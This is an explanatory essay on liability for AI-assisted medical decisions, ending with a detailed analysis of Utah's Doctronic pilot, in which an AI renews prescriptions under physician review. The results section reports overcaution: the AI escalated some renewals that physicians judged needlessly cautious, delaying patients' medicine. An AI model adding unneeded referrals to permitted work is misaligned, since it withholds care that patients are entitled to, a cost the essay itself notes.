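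In the 2020 experiment, giving the dose the AI recommended raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points, whether or not that dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. Following the AI therefore protected her more than following standard practice did. In the 2023 American sample, the two effects were 0.42 and 0.29 points. The drop might reflect changing attitudes to AI, but the researchers recruited the two samples differently. German adults gave more weight to the standard dose than to the AI's recommendation.

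When the AI recommended the high dose, doctors who accepted its advice and doctors who rejected it received similar ratings in 2023, so a doctor was in effect free to use her judgement. The pressure to agree was strongest when the AI recommended standard care, because a doctor who rejected that advice had neither the AI nor ordinary practice to support her.

These are ratings rather than verdicts, and in 2023 every average was above the midpoint of 4. Experiments in which people give a verdict show a larger effect. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists accused of missing something on a scan. In the case of a missed brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found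 it.

Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist's defense. Among people who learned how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan, only a third sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Recording its AI's error rates may therefore help a hospital defend its doctors in court, as well as protect its patients.

Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how mock jurors assign blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which an AI correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist wrongly dismissed the warning. When the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 mock jurors (75%) found against the radiologist. When the radiologist had read it both before and after, 74 of 140 (53%) did. The exact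 counts come from *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, an earlier version of the study.

The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions. Jurors may have rewarded the extra effort or the independent first opinion, but the experiment can't show which. A hospital could adopt double reading to win lawsuits and still miss as many bleeds, because clinicians who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's often stick with their own even when it is wrong.

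### How liability changes the treatment

The threshold for treating a suspected clot is a probability of 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%, where the 4 is the harm of missing a clot. If the program recommends treatment, a doctor who overrides it and misses a clot expects a lawsuit that would be as bad for her as another 4 points. Her own threshold therefore falls to 1 / (1 + 8), or about 11%, and she will treat a patient with a 15% chance of a clot, although waiting would be better for him.

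Suppose instead that the program recommends waiting, and that the risk of a lawsuit makes needless treatment 1 point worse for the doctor. Her threshold for treating rises to 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%, so she will not treat the woman with the 25% risk, who would be better off treated. In both cases, fear of liability pushes the doctor towards the program's advice.

Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that decision-makers may follow a computer's advice to reduce their own responsibility. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, argues that this leads to anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests for patients, and higher healthcare costs for everyone.

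Some pressure to agree with the AI might do good, since clinicians in several studies rejected most of an AI's corrections. But courts see only patients who came to harm, so a court that hears about a doctor's wrong override won't hear about the patients she saved by overriding the AI correctly. Tobia and colleagues point out that liability requires an injury, which limits the pressure. A doctor who is confident that the AI's advice would injure her patient is usually still safer rejecting it. For example, she would have little reason to follow advice to give an anticoagulant to a woman with a fresh head injury. The pressure is more dangerous when she has a real doubt about the advice but can't prove it.

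### Who should pay

A common argument in the economics of law is that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. With AI advice, several parties can usually prevent something. Suppose that missed clots cause €1 million of harm a year at one hospital, and that these precautions are available:

| Precaution | Who can take it | Yearly cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
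| Rereading doubtful scans | Doctors | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Testing the program on the hospital's own scanner | Hospital | €50,000 | €300,000 |
| Training the program on more rare clots | Developer | €100,000 | €300,000 |

All three are worth taking, but a party that doesn't pay for the harm has less reason to take its own.

Holding doctors liable encourages them to reread the scans, but also to order defensive tests, side with the AI, or avoid using it where they can. A doctor can't retrain the program and often can't choose another. Liability for users is therefore most defensible when they chose the tool freely and had the time and information to check it.

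If the hospital pays, it has a reason to test the program, watch for changes in its error rate and give doctors enough time. It can also press the developer for improvements, which an individual doctor can rarely do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal likewise ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But a hospital may protect itself by disciplining doctors who override the program, and a small clinic may be unable to test the program at all.

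Developer liability puts pressure on the one party that can fix a fault for every hospital at once. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, software counts as a product, and an injured person can claim for a defect without proving that the developer was careless. The directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Courts can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer may respond by improving the program, but also by raising its price, withdrawing it for rare diseases, or telling doctors to verify every output. If courts accepted that instruction as a defence, doctors would again take the blame for the program's errors.

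No-fault insurance pays the patient regardless of who made the mistake. New Zealand has long compensated people for treatment injuries this way, and in return they generally can't sue for damages. Such a scheme suits AI advice because patients rarely have the evidence to show whether the doctor, the hospital or the program was at fault. Doctors also have less reason to hide errors or to follow a recommendation they doubt. But if every hospital pays the same premium, a hospital that halves its mistakes saves nothing on insurance. Premiums could rise with a hospital's or a developer's record of injuries, though this would bring back some of the incentive to dispute claims. Insurance can also be combined with ordinary liability, as in Utah, where the company behind an AI that renews prescriptions bought malpractice insurance for it.

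A no-fault scheme leaves someone else to work out what went wrong and who was to blame. In New Zealand, a separate commissioner investigates complaints about care. A family can therefore receive money quickly while the commissioner finds out whether the doctor was careless or the hospital had never tested its program.

If a bank wrongly refuses a woman a loan, none of these schemes helps her much. The EU's product rules cover injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a missed opportunity to buy a house. She would also struggle to prove her loss, because nobody can show that she would have repaid. An explanation may help her more than a right to compensation. If it shows that her score was based on someone else's debts, the bank can correct the record and decide again.

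## Prescription renewals in Utah

People who take a drug for years need their prescriptions renewed, and American law generally reserves that job for licensed professionals. In January 2026 Utah began a trial that could hand the job in stages to an AI system built by the company Doctronic. At first the system would recommend a renewal and a physician would approve it. If that went well, the system could later send renewals straight to the pharmacy, and its recommendation would become the decision. The state had to decide which drugs to include, how much checking to require, and when the checking could stop.

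### The terms

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for one company for a limited time, to learn whether the rules should change. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms for Doctronic. Both parties had signed it by 24 October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The agreement ran for 12 months and covered about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but excluded controlled substances.

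A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks a national prescription database, then asks about her condition, side effects, allergies and other drugs. If it finds no problems, it recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers her to a physician, which is a form of deferral. It can't prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

The system can't recommend stopping a drug either. The list includes apixaban, an anticoagulant for people who have had a clot in the lungs. If a woman has taken it for six months and no longer needs it, the most the system can do is flag that something is unclear and refer her to a clinician.

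The last column of the table gives the nearest level on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level ladder of automation.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 5 |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 7 |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | 8 |

The original threshold for leaving Phase One had a serious weakness because it counted all drugs together. If 4% of the first 250 patients took anticoagulants, physicians would have checked only about ten of those cases before the system could renew anticoagulants on its own. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

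That is much better, but checking 250 cases can still miss a rare mistake. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerously wrong, there would be a 78% chance of seeing no dangerous errors in the first 250.

Utah could waive only its own rules. Some experts think the federal Food and Drug Administration also has authority over Doctronic's system. The company's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the agency for permission (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026).

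### Whether the AI was already prescribing alone

Many reports gave the impression that the AI was renewing prescriptions on its own. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Utah had let an AI renew prescriptions without a doctor. Doctronic encouraged this impression by advertising, in its *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, its authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The state had also used the phrase "autonomous AI" in its January announcement.

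These descriptions present what the agreement could eventually allow as what was already happening. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the trial was still in Phase One and that a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request. The Associated Press also reported in July that physicians were reviewing every order, although the company expected full automation soon. Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors were still "in the loop", though the AI was "doing all the work".

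These accounts confirm nothing later than Phase One. The state's FAQ, which covers another company's trial announced in October 2026, still describes Phase Two as needing approval. The Doctronic agreement's first term also ended that month, and any extension required a new state decision. Nothing in these records shows that the AI had begun renewing prescriptions alone.

### Five months of results

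The state published its first detailed figures in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these escalations too cautious.

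For 1,000 requests, these rates would give:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| AI escalated the case | 193 | 87 considered it too cautious |

If the AI had acted alone, the 65 patients in the top right would have received their drugs without the further check that a physician wanted. The 87 below them would have waited for a review that a physician thought was unnecessary. The state's AI office welcomed this caution in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it.

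Fierce Healthcare gives a higher figure of 97%, which includes renewals that a second physician found appropriate after the first didn't approve them. This method could only raise the score, because second physicians didn't review the renewals that the first had approved. If they had, and had queried 9% of them, both physicians would have supported only about 83% of the AI's recommendations.

The choice of method could determine whether a system is allowed to act alone. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, reports that the state has authorised a trial in which AI from another company, Nolla Health, issues first prescriptions for acne. In such trials, the state requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed safety stops before a company can apply to have prescriptions reviewed after they are issued. Doctronic's system would fall short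 of the agreement threshold at 91% but meet it at 97%.

### What the physicians couldn't see

A physician who reviews a Doctronic case works from the history the AI has taken. She can tell whether the AI drew a sensible conclusion from the patient's answers, and she can sometimes tell that an answer is missing. She is much less likely to notice a fact the AI never asked about.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a problem that makes renewal unsafe, and the AI's questions uncover it in 12 of them. The AI escalates those 12 and recommends renewal for the other eight. A physician who reads the same answers agrees with the AI and wrongly approves all eight.

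One of the eight might be taking apixaban, a blood thinner, and have hit her head last week. In May the state's AI office proposed extra questions for patients on such drugs about unusual bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, new painkillers and recent or planned procedures, but not about recent falls. She might have no symptoms yet and could truthfully answer no to every question.

The AI also lacks much of what a patient's regular doctor could look up. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the prescription database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but doesn't reliably include blood tests, new diagnoses or notes from a hospital stay. If a patient has developed kidney disease since the original prescription, neither the AI nor the reviewer will have that information unless she mentions it.

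The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This suggests that some of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors, but two doctors reading the same incomplete history can easily make the same mistake.

Patients' outcomes would be better evidence, but the only outcome data the state has reported is a count of incidents. Neither Doctronic nor the public reported a serious incident in the first three months. This is mildly reassuring, but a patient whose dose has slowly become wrong for her may never connect her illness with the renewal. The AI office concluded in its memorandum that nobody could yet describe the system's safety or effectiveness with confidence, partly because the patients who choose to use it may be unusual.

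Under the original thresholds, the first two phases would have covered 1,250 patients, far too few to measure rare harms directly. If physicians' renewals led to serious harm in one case in 1,000 and the AI's in two, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A smaller study could still find out what the AI misses. An independent physician could take a full history from each of a few hundred randomly chosen patients without seeing the AI's history, and then compare the two. Researchers would learn of the fall without having to wait for the patient to bleed.

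A March commentary in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), criticised the trial for having no planned independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and its slides mention outside validation of the reported data. This should show whether the 91% figure is accurate. It could also show whether the renewals were safe, but only if the evaluators contact patients rather than just recheck the AI's records.

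### Missed doses and missed visits

Doctronic justifies the system by saying that many people don't take the drugs they need. The AI office cites estimates linking this to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It also reports that new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and that about 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. Someone who runs out of an anticoagulant while waiting could have another clot, so refusing or delaying a renewal isn't necessarily safer.

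But the number of deaths is a poor guide to how many the AI could prevent. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, but that figure includes people who can't afford their medicine. Quicker renewals won't help them much. After three months, the state had no robust evidence of benefits, only anecdotes about conveniences such as round-the-clock access and help in several languages.

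In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Eleven of its 14 members asked for an immediate suspension of the trial. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient might have new side effects or might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), relied on the fact that a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a reasonable answer about the risk in April, but not about the later phases, when a physician would no longer approve every renewal. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

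The board may also describe ordinary renewals as more careful than they are. The AI office points out that a doctor covering for a colleague often approves a queue of requests with little review of each, and that pharmacists in most states can issue some emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. If that is the alternative, an AI that asks every patient about side effects might be an improvement.

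The office used this comparison to argue against making Doctronic obtain patients' full health records. It recommended that the company encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask those who decline why. It also argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which records matter most. But the office considerably weakened its argument by proposing, in the same memorandum, to require recent blood tests for several drugs still on the list, including apixaban. The state has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

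Even a perfectly safe renewal could leave another health problem unnoticed. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients to come in, as the *JAMA Health Forum* commentary points out, and can then check for other problems. A man who visits only to renew his blood pressure tablets may find out that he has diabetes. The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, but that visit can be a video call, which is a poor way to detect high blood sugar.

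How much this matters depends on who uses the system. A patient who would otherwise have gone without her drug gains a lot and loses no visit, while one with a regular doctor gains some convenience but may lose a check-up. The figures published in May don't separate these groups, so they can't show whether the system mostly provides care that people lacked or replaces care they already had.

### Insurance and disclaimers

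Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But in May, the AI office found a clause in the company's terms of service stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also denied that using the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

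The disclaimers could reduce what the insurance pays, because liability insurance normally covers only what the insured company legally owes. Suppose an unsafe renewal causes a bleed that costs a patient $300,000. If she had paid almost nothing in fees and a court enforced the disclaimers' limit on liability, the company would owe her $200, and the policy would cover no more than that.

A court might well refuse to enforce such terms. The agreement with the state says it leaves patients' legal remedies intact, but a patient may still have signed some of them away in a separate contract with the company.

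The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice disclaimer and removing the limit on damages for renewals. It now says that companies in these trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and must either insure themselves against their AI's errors or show that they can pay. These conditions are sensible, but the state should have set them before the first patient used the system.

The state also says that a licensed physician's name appears on every prescription, so that someone is accountable. In the later phases, that physician may never have seen the case. Under the agreement, the licensing division won't discipline her merely for being the named prescriber. This protects her from some of the misplaced blame that Elish describes, though a patient could presumably still sue her. But the protection applies only if she has no direct contact with the patient or with another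 health care provider. A physician who phones a patient to ask about recent falls could take on more professional risk than one who lets the renewal go through.
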